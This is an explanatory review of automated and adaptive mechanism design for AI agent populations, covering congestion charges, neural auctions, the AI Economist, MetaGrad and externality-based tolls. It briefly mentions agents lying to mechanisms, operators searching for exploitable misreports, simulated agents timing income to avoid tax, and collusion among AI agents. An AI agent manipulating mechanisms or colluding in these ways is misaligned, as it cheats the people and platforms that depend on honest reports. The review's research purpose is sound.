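# Automated and adaptive mechanism design for very large populations of AI agents

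## What a central incentive mechanism does for a population of AI agents

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to design rules under which self-interested parties produce a good collective result. A *game* is any situation in which what one party gets depends on what the others do, and a *strategy* is a party's plan of action in it. A *mechanism* is the set of rules that turns the agents' actions or reports into outcomes, payments and sanctions, and the *designer* is the central party that chooses those rules. The agents here are AI systems that book, buy, negotiate or run computing jobs for an *operator*, the person or firm that runs them. The designer can set charges, rewards, penalties and conditions of access, but cannot control how anyone builds or trains the agents.

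### Two servers

A small example illustrates most of the ideas. Many agents each have a job to run and choose between two servers. The slow server takes 1 unit of time however many agents use it. The fast server takes x units, where x is the share of agents using it, so its delay rises from almost 0 when few agents use it to 1 when all of them do.

As long as some agents remain on the slow server, x is below 1, so the fast server is quicker and any of them does better by moving. All the agents therefore end up on the fast server and wait 1. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. It is also wasteful, because the average delay with a share x on the fast server is x·x + (1 − x)·1 = x² − x + 1, which has a minimum of 3/4 at x = 1/2. *Social welfare* is the designer's measure of how well the population does, usually a weighted sum of the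 agents' utilities. Here every agent counts equally, so raising welfare means lowering the average delay.

The agents will not keep to the better split on their own. At x = 1/2, an agent on the slow server waits 1 but could wait 1/2 on the fast one, so the *exploitability* of the arrangement (the most that any one agent could gain by deviating) is 1/2. An agent that switches ignores its *externality*, the harm or benefit its action brings to the others. In a population of n agents, switching saves the agent 1 − x but adds 1/n to the delay of each of the xn agents already on the fast server, a total of x. The switch therefore reduces the population's total delay only while x is below 1/2.

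A charge on the fast server makes a newcomer account for the delay it adds for others. If the charge is τ and agents value a unit of money the same as a unit of delay, they spread out until delay plus charge is the same on both servers, x + τ = 1. A charge of 1/2 gives x = 1/2, which is the best split, and equals the externality there. The designer collects an average of 1/4 per agent and refunds it equally to everyone. A fast-server user now bears 1/2 in delay plus 1/2 in charge minus 1/4 in refund, and a slow-server user bears 1 in delay minus 1/4 in refund, so both bear 3/4. Everyone is better off than before, and nobody wants to switch. The refund does not undo the charge because, in a large population, an agent's own choice hardly changes its refund.

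The designer's calculation has the form of a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a choice and the followers respond. The designer works backwards from the followers' response. A charge τ produces x = 1 − τ and hence an average delay of 1 − τ + τ², so the designer picks the τ that minimises this delay.

The followers don't need to calculate anything. A *no-regret learner* is an agent whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. If an agent tries both servers over thousands of jobs, and its average payoff is no worse than if it had always used the better one, it has behaved like a no-regret learner over those jobs. It can do this without knowing x or that other agents exist, so the definition is a convenient model of software that learns by trial and error.

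### Private information

In the example the designer knew everything that mattered, but usually the agents know something the designer does not, such as how urgent a job is. If a platform lets every agent that reports an urgent job use the fast server for free, every agent will report one. A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if truthful reporting is each agent's best choice.

*Complexity of Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) uses two versions of this requirement. The stronger version makes truthful reporting best for an agent whatever the other agents report, while the weaker one makes it best on average, provided the others are truthful too. The stronger version still holds when some agents behave irrationally, but it often reduces welfare to some extent.

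By the revelation principle, a designer who can reach an outcome with some mechanism can also reach it with an incentive compatible one. Conitzer and Sandholm describe how to construct it by adding an interface layer between the agents and the original mechanism. Each agent tells the layer its preferences, and the layer submits the report that serves that agent best. Agents then gain nothing by lying to the layer, and the results are the same as before, so the designer can search only truthful mechanisms.

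### What "automated" adds

Classical theorists derive mechanisms by hand for broad classes of settings. The best-known example, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, charges each agent for the harm its report does to the others, much as the server charge does. It needs no prior information about the agents' preferences. But Conitzer and Sandholm stress that such mechanisms rest on restrictive assumptions, most often that agents can pay one another, are risk neutral and value money independently of everything else.

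They proposed treating each setting as a separate optimisation problem. The input is the number of agents, each agent's possible *types* (its possible preferences) and the designer's probabilities over those types. The output is the best mechanism for that setting among those that agents cannot manipulate. *Automated mechanism design* means computing a mechanism in this way, by optimisation or learning. In their March 2025 survey, *Automated Mechanism Design*, Curry, Fan and colleagues trace the term to the same two researchers.

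Tailoring a mechanism to its setting can also get around impossibility results. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, when there are three or more possible outcomes, every mechanism that does not always choose one agent's favorite outcome gives some agent a reason to lie under some preferences. But a tailored mechanism only has to work for the preferences that can occur in its setting, which may not include those.

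Finding the best mechanism can take a lot of computation. The optimisation has one variable for the probability of each outcome under each combination of reported types. The constraints require that no agent do better with a false report than with a true one. If the mechanism may randomise, the problem is a linear program, which standard solvers handle efficiently for a fixed number of agents. If it must pick a definite outcome each time and cannot use payments, Conitzer and Sandholm proved the problem NP-complete even with two agents, so an algorithm that is fast on every instance is unlikely to exist.

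In *Open problem*, a note written for a 2015 research programme and posted in October 2026, Conitzer (2026) points out that payments make the deterministic problem easy if they may leave the system and do not count as a loss. He lists the question as open when payments must sum to zero, as they do with the refund in the server example, even for a small fixed number of agents who must each be willing to take part.

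Researchers have since added two alternatives to linear programming: choosing a mechanism from samples of past behaviour, and training a neural network to represent one. Most of this work concerns auctions that maximise a seller's revenue. Curry and colleagues knew of no one who had used the very general techniques to deploy an important real-world mechanism.

### What "adaptive" adds

How well a rule computed in advance works depends on how accurately the designer described the setting. Suppose an upgrade cuts the slow server's delay from 1 to 0.6. The best split is now x = 0.3, and the right charge is 0.3. If the designer leaves the charge at 1/2, only a tenth of the agents use the fast server, and the average delay is 0.55, compared with 0.51 under the right charge and 0.6 with no charge.

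An *adaptive mechanism* changes its rules in response to observed behaviour. In the server example, the simplest adaptive mechanism raises the charge for the fast server when it is too full and lowers the charge when it is too empty. Whether the charge settles depends on how the agents are learning in the meantime.

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) takes that learning into account explicitly. Its planner observes the learners' actions and gives them extra rewards and punishments, aiming to maximise the sum of their original rewards. These added incentives are not counted in that sum and affect it only by changing what the learners do next, so an ordinary learning rule gives the planner no signal for adjusting them. The planner therefore works out each learner's next update and adjusts the incentives so that those updates increase the sum.

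The test games were small social dilemmas such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player is tempted to defect even though both would do better if both cooperated. The learners came to cooperate with each other only when the planner was present. Its payments shrank towards zero as defection became rare, because there was less defection to punish. The experiment had only two learners, each with a single adjustable parameter, so it demonstrates the principle but does not test it at scale.

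### Three difficulties of size

To judge a rule, the designer has to know how the agents will respond, and each agent's best choice depends on everyone else's. With two servers and n agents there are 2ⁿ joint choices, more than a billion at n = 30. The designer doesn't have to consider each one in the server example because the agents are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping any two changes nothing, so the single number x describes the whole population. One number can't describe agents with different jobs, budgets and trading partners, and computing their equilibrium can be intractable. A mechanism written as a table, with an outcome for every combination of reports, grows just as fast. For fifty agents with two possible types each, the table has about 10¹⁵ rows.

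Even a designer who knows the right rule has to observe the agents and pay or charge them. Charging for the fast server requires metering each agent's use and billing for it. The equal refund also requires a reliable count of the agents, since an operator who registers a thousand idle agents would collect a thousand refunds. The planner of Baumann and colleagues requires more, because it pays each learner separately and, in the basic version, needs access to the learners' internal parameters. They also describe a variant that estimates these parameters from observed actions.

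In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, note that when many people and firms control the agents, there may be nobody with access to the state of the whole system. They add that collecting and acting on a large set of preferences can easily exceed the capacity of any single point of coordination. They therefore argue for markets, which distribute the work, but allow that central oversight can operate alongside them at some scales. The server charge is already a compromise of this kind, since the designer sets one price and the agents make their own choices.

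The complexity of each agent is a separate problem, whatever the size of the population. Each agent in the example has only two possible actions, but an agent built on a large language model reads and writes text, calls software tools, and may do things that the rule writers did not anticipate. No formula like x = 1 − τ describes its response. The designer has to run the agent to find out how it responds, pay for each run, and start again when the operator switches to a new model.

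### Whose goals, and whose rules

In its research call *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds work on cooperation between AI systems, asks for automated and adaptive mechanism design that can handle very large numbers of agents, much more complex agents, or both. It excludes projects in which the agents share rewards, or in which success depends on controlling how every agent is designed or trained, because it wants methods that still work when agents with conflicting goals meet in the real world.

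An agent can be self-interested in this sense simply by serving its user faithfully. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of two personal assistants that conflict because each is trying to book the same holiday accommodation for its user on the same date. Conitzer and Sandholm gave another reason to expect strategic behaviour from software. An expert has to write a manipulative reporting program only once, and operators can then copy it to any number of agents, including those of unsophisticated users. It is an empirical question whether today's language-model agents respond to a charge as self-interested agents would.

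Under a central mechanism, one party sets the incentives for all the agents. The foundation also funds work on peer incentives, where the agents reward or punish one another.

The foundation tells applicants that a proposal is stronger if it names a plausible institution for this role. A cloud provider is closest to the server example, since it already meters load and bills accounts. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to compete for shared resources such as computing power and high-priority execution slots. A marketplace can set fees and conditions of entry, and in their account could issue cryptographically signed credentials that record a seller agent's track record. Whoever runs a payment protocol could attach a fee or deposit to each transfer across many marketplaces, but would learn little about what the money was for. A regulator can impose sanctions, revoke credentials or outlaw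 transactions with unregistered agents, but would probably depend on the other three for its data.

The choice of designer matters even when it leaves the rule unchanged. A profit-seeking provider in the server example would also charge 1/2, because its revenue per head, τ(1 − τ), peaks there. The average delay would still fall to 3/4. But if the provider keeps the money, it takes the entire gain, because a fast-server user bears a delay of 1/2 and pays 1/2, while a slow-server user bears a delay of 1, so both bear the same total as they did with no mechanism.

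### Why researchers are asking now

Tomašev and colleagues expect large fractions of humanity to have personal AI assistants in the near future, and even larger numbers of agents to operate independently of any individual. They argue that, on the present course, these agents will form an unplanned economy closely connected to the human one. As a warning, they cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse widely attributed to automated trading programs reacting to one another faster than people could intervene, though the analogy is limited because those programs were much simpler than AI agents. Since people often won't be able to oversee the agents in real time, they want guardrails in place beforehand. They also caution that older coordination methods may not carry over, because researchers developed them for small groups or assumed that they could train the agents or inspect their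 internal states.

Funders have taken up the same concern. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, catalogues dangers such as miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It helped inspire a joint funding call of up to $10 million, which opened on 11 June 2026. The partners are the foundation, Google DeepMind, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA, with support from Google.org. In its announcement, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), Google DeepMind predicts that millions of agents built by different organisations will soon negotiate and transact with one another.

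In the text of Schmidt Sciences' call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the funders describe the present more cautiously. They write that most current cases are teams of agents under a single actor, and that ecosystems with many independent actors are only beginning to emerge. Among many other things, they ask for adaptive mechanism design that promotes cooperation or prevents collusion among agents built on frontier models. The same item covers circuit breakers, limits on how fast agents may act, and agents designed to foster cooperation where a central mechanism is undesirable or infeasible.

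The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* offers grants in two tiers, up to $300,000 and $300,000 to $1 million, each lasting one to two years. Applications closed in August 2026, with decisions due in the autumn. As of 26 October 2026, the foundation's posts included no announcement of awards from the fund.

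## Computing a rule against simulated self-interested agents

Before putting a rule into force, a designer can try it on simulated agents and have a computer search for a better one. Corecco, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation*, formulate this search as a two-level problem. Let θ be the mechanism's adjustable numbers, such as a charge, a set of tax rates or the weights of a neural network, and let π be the agents' strategies. The designer chooses θ to maximise a score G(θ, π), subject to π being a Nash equilibrium of the game that θ creates. In the server example, θ is the charge, π is summarised by the share x of agents on the fast server, and G is the negative of the average delay.

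Every new value of θ creates a new game, and the designer must find that game's equilibrium before it can compute the score. Finding even one equilibrium of a two-player game is *PPAD-complete*. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists, because a chain of steps leads to one from a known starting point, but the chain may be exponentially long. A fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class, and nobody has found one. The full two-level problem is NP-hard in general, and each extra player adds computation.

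The formulation is also ambiguous when a game has several equilibria, and it lets the designer assume that agents will reach the best one. For example, if all agents must settle on one of two message formats, "everyone uses A" and "everyone uses B" are both equilibria, and a rule that works well under A may work badly under B. Corecco and colleagues set this problem aside in their definition, as does much of the work on computing rules.

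The hardness results concern the worst case, and many games are easy, such as the server game, which takes one line of algebra. In practice, researchers don't try to guarantee an optimum. They start from some θ, estimate which small change would raise the score, make that change and repeat.

### Three ways to improve a rule

The server example is simple enough to try each method by hand. If p is the charge on the fast server and the share x moves a tenth of the way in each round towards the level at which both servers cost the same, the new share is x + 0.1(1 − p − x). As before, the share settles at x = 1 − p, and the average delay is x² + 1 − x.

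The crudest method is trial perturbation, in which the designer changes the charge slightly, lets the agents settle, and compares the results. The agents settle at a delay of 0.7941 when p = 0.29 and 0.7861 when p = 0.31. The delay falls by 0.008 as the charge rises by 0.02, a slope of −0.4, so the designer should raise the charge. This method requires no knowledge of how the agents work, but a mechanism with a thousand parameters needs a pair of runs for each one. Randomly changing all the parameters at once takes fewer runs but gives a noisier estimate.

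Chance differences between runs add more noise. Running both versions of the rule with the same random seed reduces this noise only if chance affects both versions similarly. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) studies when this works in a simulated economy, with and without a universal basic income.

The designer can also differentiate through the agents' learning steps. If it knows the formula agents use to update their strategies, it can use the chain rule to calculate how a slightly different charge would have changed each update. In the server example, raising p by a small amount lowers x by 0.1 times that amount after one round. After ten rounds the factor is 0.65, and it approaches 1 with more rounds. A short simulation therefore gives the right direction here but understates how far the agents will eventually move. A longer one is more accurate, but the computer has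 to store or recompute more steps.

Implicit differentiation skips the path and looks only at where it ends. Let F be one round of learning. At rest, another round changes nothing, so π = F(θ, π). Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives

dπ/dθ = ∂F/∂θ + (∂F/∂π)(dπ/dθ),

and therefore

dπ/dθ = (I − ∂F/∂π)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ,

where I is the identity matrix. In the server example F(p, x) = x + 0.1(1 − p − x), so ∂F/∂x = 0.9 and ∂F/∂p = −0.1. Hence dx/dp = −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1, which agrees with x = 1 − p. The speed of learning has cancelled out. If the agents moved half of the way in each round, the answer would be −0.5/(1 − 0.5), again −1.

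The average delay changes by 2x − 1 per unit of x, and x changes by −1 per unit of charge, so the delay changes by (2x − 1)(−1) = 1 − 2x per unit of charge. With no charge, x = 1 and this derivative is −1, so a small charge reduces the delay. The derivative reaches zero at x = 1/2, where p = 1/2, the same charge as in the earlier calculation.

Implicit differentiation works only if the agents' learning converges to a fixed point. It also needs I − ∂F/∂π to be invertible, and this matrix becomes very large with many different agents. Corecco and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the derivative through the learning steps converges to the derivative at the fixed point. Learning must converge for every θ close to the current one, and the agents' payoffs must respond weakly enough to changes in strategy, relative to the randomness the model builds into the agents' choices. The paper's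 algorithm, AMID, differentiates through the learning steps.

It is debatable whether the designer should want the fixed-point answer. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* that only the final rule matters, and that the agents' full response to each provisional rule need not give the best search direction. They instead differentiate through a single learning step, which takes much less computation, though their experiments show how it can mislead the search.

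All three methods can get stuck where agents don't respond to small changes in the rule. If the designer starts with a subsidy of 0.2 for the fast server, everyone uses it, and they would still use it at a subsidy of 0.19 or 0.21. So the slope is zero, even though a charge of 1/2 would be far better.

### Penalising the gain from a false report

When agents report their preferences instead of acting directly, the designer can train a neural network to serve as the mechanism. The best-known early example is RegretNet, an auction network by Dütting and colleagues. As Curry and colleagues describe it, the network takes every bidder's reported values as input and produces an allocation and a set of payments. Its architecture prevents it from selling the same item twice or charging a bidder more than its reported value for what it receives.

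The architecture does not guarantee truthfulness, so training adds a penalty. For a sample of true values, the program holds the network fixed and searches for the false report that would benefit each bidder most. The average gain from these reports, called regret, counts against revenue in the training score. (This differs from the regret in "no-regret learner".) The average gain falls to nearly zero during training.

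A measured gain of nearly zero doesn't prove that the mechanism is incentive compatible. The search for a profitable lie may miss the best one, so the measured gain is only a lower bound on the true gain for the values tested. The average gain can also be tiny even when a few agents gain a lot. Suppose one type of agent in 10,000 can gain 50 units by lying and the others can gain nothing. The average gain is 0.005, and a test on 1,000 random types will fail to include the type that gains about nine times in ten. Operators of software agents could search for such cases deliberately. Curry and colleagues add that even a small gain from lying may cause a larger shift in what bidders report. The designer's revenue estimate would then be wrong too, because it assumed truthful reports.

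The newer GemNet, by Wang and colleagues, doesn't need a penalty for false reports. It offers each bidder a menu of bundles and prices that depends only on what the *other* bidders reported, then picks the entry that is best for the bidder according to its own report. A bidder can't change its menu by lying, so lying can't get it a better entry. Several bidders could still end up with the same item, but training makes this rare, and a final optimisation step adjusts the prices to rule it out. Curry and colleagues called GemNet the state of the art in March 2025. Researchers have also used the penalty method outside auctions, for example in two-sided matching, where no mechanism can be both fully stable and fully truthful.

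### The AI Economist

Taxes, charges and sanctions mostly apply to what agents do over many steps, so there is no single report to check. Researchers have simulated both the agents and the rule-maker with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and reward. The best-known project is the AI Economist, led by Salesforce researchers. Its first paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported that the learned taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over the best-known tax formula. Later versions changed the experiments and reported smaller gains.

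The revised version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) uses a simulated economy called Gather-Trade-Build, with 4 agents on a 25-by-25 grid or 10 agents on a 40-by-40 grid. The agents collect wood and stone, trade them for coins, and build houses. A house uses one unit of each material and earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. Every action takes labour, and building takes ten times as much as moving. An agent's utility rises with its coins, by slightly less for each extra coin, and falls with its labour. Highly skilled agents learned to buy materials and build, while the others learned to gather and sell, although no rule required them to specialise.

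The designer, also a neural network, sets income tax. A simulation lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the designer picks a marginal rate for each of seven fixed income brackets, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%, which gives about 1.8 billion possible schedules. The revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares. The designer's inputs include incomes, possessions and market activity, but not skill. Zheng and colleagues tried two versions of social welfare: an average of utilities that gives more weight to the poor, and equality multiplied by total income.

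Training agents and designer together is unstable because each changes the problem that the other is trying to solve. If an untrained agent faces high taxes and labour costs, it may learn to do nothing at all. The researchers therefore introduced the difficulties gradually:

- In a first phase without taxes, they raised the cost of labour step by step. (The text gives the length of this phase as 50 million steps, the table of settings as 25 million.)
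- In a second phase of 1 billion steps, they capped tax rates at 10% and then lifted the cap over 27 million steps.
- Early in the second phase they also kept the designer's choices highly random, so that the agents would learn to respond to many different tax rates before the designer started to optimise.

The journal version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) shows that the designer's score oscillates substantially early in training, even with this schedule.

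### The gains over the Saez formula

The main baseline was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. It gives the best marginal tax rate at each income level in a simple economy where people only choose how much to work, once. In simplified notation, the rate is

(1 − g) / (1 − g + a·e).

Here g is the average weight the designer gives to people above that income, and a measures how quickly incomes thin out above it. The *elasticity*, e, is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep rises by 1%. With g = 0.5, a = 2 and e = 0.5, the rate is a third. A higher elasticity means taxes discourage more work, so the formula gives a lower rate.

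Zheng and colleagues first tested their method in a one-step economy of 100 agents that fits the assumptions of the Saez formula. The learned taxes were almost the same as the Saez taxes, and welfare was almost the same under both. This is a useful check of the method, but it provides little evidence about larger populations, because in that economy an agent's best choice does not depend on how much the others work.

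In Gather-Trade-Build with 4 agents, the learned taxes beat the Saez taxes by 8% on the weighted average of utilities and by 12% on equality times productivity. With 10 agents, the gains were smaller, at 2% and 8.6%. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the method keeps working with more agents, but two population sizes on different maps are too few to establish a trend.

The comparison was fair to Saez in one important respect, because the researchers tried many elasticities and used the one that performed best, about 3. An ordinary statistical estimate from the simulated data was about 0.87. With the illustrative g and a above, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 would cut the tax rate from 22% to 8%. The researchers attribute much of the mismatch to trade. The top builder bought fewer materials when its tax rose, so prices fell and the two least skilled agents earned less,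 although neither was near that tax bracket. The Saez formula assumes no such effects. *LLM Economist* (2025), which uses language models in a similar simulation, makes the same objection to the formula.

The agents also learned to reduce their taxes by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. This worked because the learned schedule set its highest rates on middle incomes and lower rates above them. Suppose the tax is 50% on the first 100 coins and 10% on the rest. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, while one that earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other pays 60. The learned taxes still produced more welfare than the alternatives. But the agents had no way to hide income, as the journal version notes, so the experiment did not test evasion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the welfare ranking depends more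 broadly on how welfare is defined and on agents not responding in ways the model leaves out.

All the agents share one neural network and differ only in their inputs, such as skill and location. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) objects that this prevents any agent from learning something before its competitors do. This is a serious limitation for modeling AI agents from rival operators, where one firm may discover a trick months before the others. *Large Legislative Models* (2024) compared several methods for AI-designed policy and concluded that the earlier ones are too complex for the existing simulations, where a single static tax rate is enough. If so, these simulations are a poor test of whether a rule that reacts to the state of the economy is worth having.

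The most direct challenge came from Yang and colleagues, who rebuilt the core of the AI Economist from its published description. Their version, which introduced taxes gradually, never overtook a fixed schedule based on US federal rates. They used a smaller map, episodes a tenth as long and only four runs, so this is not an exact replication. They suspect that the training schedule is hard to tune. The result at least suggests that the original gains depend on training details.

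### Looking ahead to what agents will learn

An ordinary reinforcement learner may do badly as a designer because, as Baumann and colleagues explained, incentives often affect welfare only by changing what the agents do next. Yang and colleagues add that the designer may be offering a different incentive by the time the change shows up in a later episode, so the wrong incentive gets the credit. The AI Economist partly avoids this problem because its agents can see the tax rates and have learned to react to them immediately.

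They demonstrate the problem with a small game called Escape Room. An agent gets 10 points for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1 point. The designer can add a bonus of up to 2 points for any action. With five agents and two needed at the lever, the best plan is to give two agents slightly more than 1 point each for pulling it. The other three then leave and earn 30 points between them. Subtracting 2 points for the lever and about 2 for the bonuses gives a total of about 26. A bonus below 1 point has no effect, so a designer that starts with small bonuses gets no useful feedback.

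Their method, MetaGrad, uses the agents' learning rule directly. The agents play under the current incentives, update their strategies once, and play again while the designer measures welfare. The designer then uses the chain rule to compute how slightly different incentives would have changed the agents' updates and, through them, the measured welfare. Baumann and colleagues' planner, which works in a similar way, became numerically unstable when Yang and colleagues extended it to games with several steps.

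MetaGrad reached the best possible result in Escape Room, about 26 points with 5 agents and about 40 with 10. The ordinary reinforcement-learning designer failed in seven of its eight runs, and the successful run used the same random seed as the search for its settings. In Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a river, MetaGrad got one of two agents to clean while the other picked apples. The network in Escape Room sets one bonus for each type of action instead of one for each agent, so the number of outputs does not grow with the population.

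The results in Gather-Trade-Build were more mixed. When the agents had no earlier training, MetaGrad's taxes produced more welfare than either the federal schedule or the rebuilt AI Economist. The gain came from more economic activity, though equality fell somewhat. When the agents had first trained without taxes, MetaGrad beat the federal schedule in three of four runs, and welfare suddenly dropped in the other.

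One of these runs shows the weakness of looking only one step ahead. By episode 1,300, MetaGrad had found taxes that made incomes almost equal, and its welfare score rose sharply because the skilled agents were still working as before. Then they learned that work no longer paid. Production fell to its lowest point around episode 8,900, and the designer changed course. From about episode 25,000 production recovered, while equality stayed roughly constant. Such a mistake only wastes computing time in a simulation, but a designer that learned this way on a live platform would put real users through the slump.

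Like the basic version of Baumann and colleagues' planner, MetaGrad requires access to the agents' internals, which independent operators are unlikely to share. Yang and colleagues suggest training copies that imitate the agents' observed behaviour and differentiating through those copies. The designer would then rely on the copies to predict how the real agents learn under incentives they have never faced.

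### Scoring the whole learning path

*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) optimizes the mechanism over a much longer horizon. Participants start with random strategies and learn for a fixed number of steps while the mechanism stays the same. The mechanism is scored on its total return over all those steps and updated once, and then the participants start again from scratch. Because neither side has to learn while the other is changing, the method doesn't need the gradual training schedule of the AI Economist.

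The score can differ greatly from G(θ, π) because it counts the results on the way to equilibrium. In the server example, suppose everyone starts on the fast server and the share moves a tenth of the way to its resting point in each round. Over the first ten rounds, the constant charge that gives the lowest total delay is about 1.09, because a high charge moves agents away faster. If that charge stayed in place, it would eventually drive everyone off the fast server, and the average delay would be 1, no better than with no charge. Over fifty rounds, the best constant charge is about 0.57, already close to 1/2. The designer therefore has to choose a horizon that matches how long the rule will be in force.

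Balaguer and colleagues describe two versions of their method. One differentiates through the participants' learning, and the other tries small changes to the mechanism. The second needs no access to the participants' internals, but it runs 256 slightly different copies of the mechanism for each update. With 50 learning steps per copy and 10,000 updates, this comes to 128 million learning steps for a game between two players with two moves each.

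They tested both versions on twelve such games, with the mechanism as one of the players. It matched the best of the standard strategies in eleven games and did significantly better in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They then used the differentiating version in a game where four participants each decide how much of an endowment to put into a common pool, which grows by 60% before the mechanism divides it. Under an equal split, a participant gets back only 0.4 for each unit it puts in, so it does better by contributing nothing. The trained mechanism produced more total welfare than an equal split, a random one, or a split in proportion to contributions. It also did well with 236 groups of human players, although the researchers removed 39% of the responses because of dropouts. The simulated participants were very simple, each with a single number for its strategy.

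### Attempts at larger populations

Of the experiments above in which agents affect one another, the largest with a reported population size had ten agents. More recent work has mostly scaled up by simplifying what each agent responds to. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* uses an economy from an earlier simulator, TaxAI, with one government and a large population of households. Training on the full state of every household would be infeasible, so each household responds to group averages and similar statistics. Corecco and colleagues' AMID goes further and replaces the population with its distribution.

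*Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) uses the same kind of statistics but adds more governments. Each government sets taxes and social spending for its own group of households, then adjusts its tax on capital after observing what the other governments did in the previous period. This setup more closely resembles competing platforms, where no single designer sets the rules for everyone. On the theoretical side, *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a two-level framework for independent agents and analyzes when the computation converges.

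Group statistics work well when agents affect one another mainly through prices or totals. But in the four-agent version of Gather-Trade-Build, the earnings of the two poorest agents depended on how much one builder bought, and an average over the population would hide that link. A marketplace where a few large agents do most of the buying would have the same problem, no matter how many small agents it also had.

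## Adjusting charges from observed behaviour

The accuracy of a charge computed in a simulation depends on how closely the simulated agents match the real ones. A designer can instead impose a rough charge and correct it as the real agents respond. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule for doing this without access to the agents' internals or a model of how they learn. It develops an approach from *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (2022).

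### Charging for the current externality

In each round, the designer observes what the agents are doing, calculates the externality of each action and moves the charge part of the way towards it. If p is the charge, x the agents' behaviour and e(x) the externality, the new charge is

p′ = p + β(e(x) − p),

where the step size β is between 0 and 1. In general p and e(x) are lists with an entry for each agent or each action. If an action benefits the others, its charge becomes a subsidy.

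The externality is the gap between two marginal costs. Let Φ be the social cost, which the designer wants to minimise, and ℓᵢ the cost that agent i bears before any charge. Then

eᵢ = ∂Φ/∂xᵢ − ∂ℓᵢ/∂xᵢ.

In the server example, this is x for the fast server and 0 for the slow one, so the update is p′ = p + β(x − p). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through the same example with a toll equal to x, which produces the best split.

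The designer needs to know the externality only at the agents' current behaviour. In the server example, the designer must know the load on each server and how fast its delay rises with load. In general, the designer needs each agent's marginal cost or, in a very large population, the cost of each action. Less is enough in some energy systems, where an agent's private cost depends only on its own consumption and counts equally in the social cost, so it cancels out of eᵢ and leaves only the public cost.

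But if some jobs are more urgent than others, the harm from congestion depends on whose jobs it delays, which can't be determined from load alone. Maheshwari and colleagues leave estimating such unknowns to future work. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), the designer alternates between probing the agents to learn their types and setting incentives from its current estimates. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) also estimates preferences from noisy responses, in games where today's actions change the conditions that agents face later.

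The charge stops moving only when it equals the externality of the behaviour the agents have settled into. Each agent's own marginal cost plus its charge then equals the marginal cost to society, so when an agent minimises its total cost, including the charge, no small change in its action would lower the social cost. Maheshwari and colleagues assume that the social cost is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, so a point that no small change can improve is the optimum. They also assume that each charge leads to exactly one equilibrium, which doesn't jump when the charge changes slightly. Under these assumptions, the charge can come to rest at exactly one value, which produces the social optimum. The argument also requires agents to count a unit of charge as a unit of cost, so it doesn't hold for agents that underweight charges.

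The methods in the previous section, which follow the slope of the social cost, offer no such assurance. Maheshwari and colleagues give an example with two roads, each with a delay equal to its share of the traffic. If the tolls are equal, the average delay is 1/2. If the tolls differ by more than 1, everyone takes the road with the lower toll and has a delay of 1, and a small change in either toll doesn't change anyone's route. The slope is then zero, so a designer that follows it leaves the tolls unchanged. The externality is still 1 on the crowded road and 0 on the empty one, so the externality rule moves both tolls.

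The rule also moves away from the earlier subsidy of 0.2 for the fast server. Under that subsidy x = 1, and with β = 0.25 the first update replaces the subsidy with a charge of 0.1.

### How fast the charge can move

Suppose the agents settle at x = 1 − p before each update. The update becomes p′ = p + β(1 − 2p), which multiplies the gap between the charge and 1/2 by 1 − 2β. Starting from no charge, the results are:

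| Step size β | Charge in successive rounds |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0, 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375, … |
| 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, … |
| 0.75 | 0, 0.75, 0.375, 0.5625, … |
| 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, … |

With β = 1, the charge alternates between 0 and 1 for ever. When it is 0, everyone uses the fast server and the externality is 1, so the designer raises the charge to 1. Everyone then leaves, the externality falls to 0, and the designer removes the charge. The average delay is 1 in every round, no better than without a mechanism.

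The safe step size depends on how strongly the agents respond. If the fast server's delay were x⁴ instead of x, the externality would be 4x⁴ and the right charge would be 0.8. Each update would multiply the gap by 1 − 5β, so the charge would converge only for β below 0.4. A step of 0.5, which is ideal in the original example, would not converge. A designer that doesn't know how the delay rises can't tell in advance which steps are safe.

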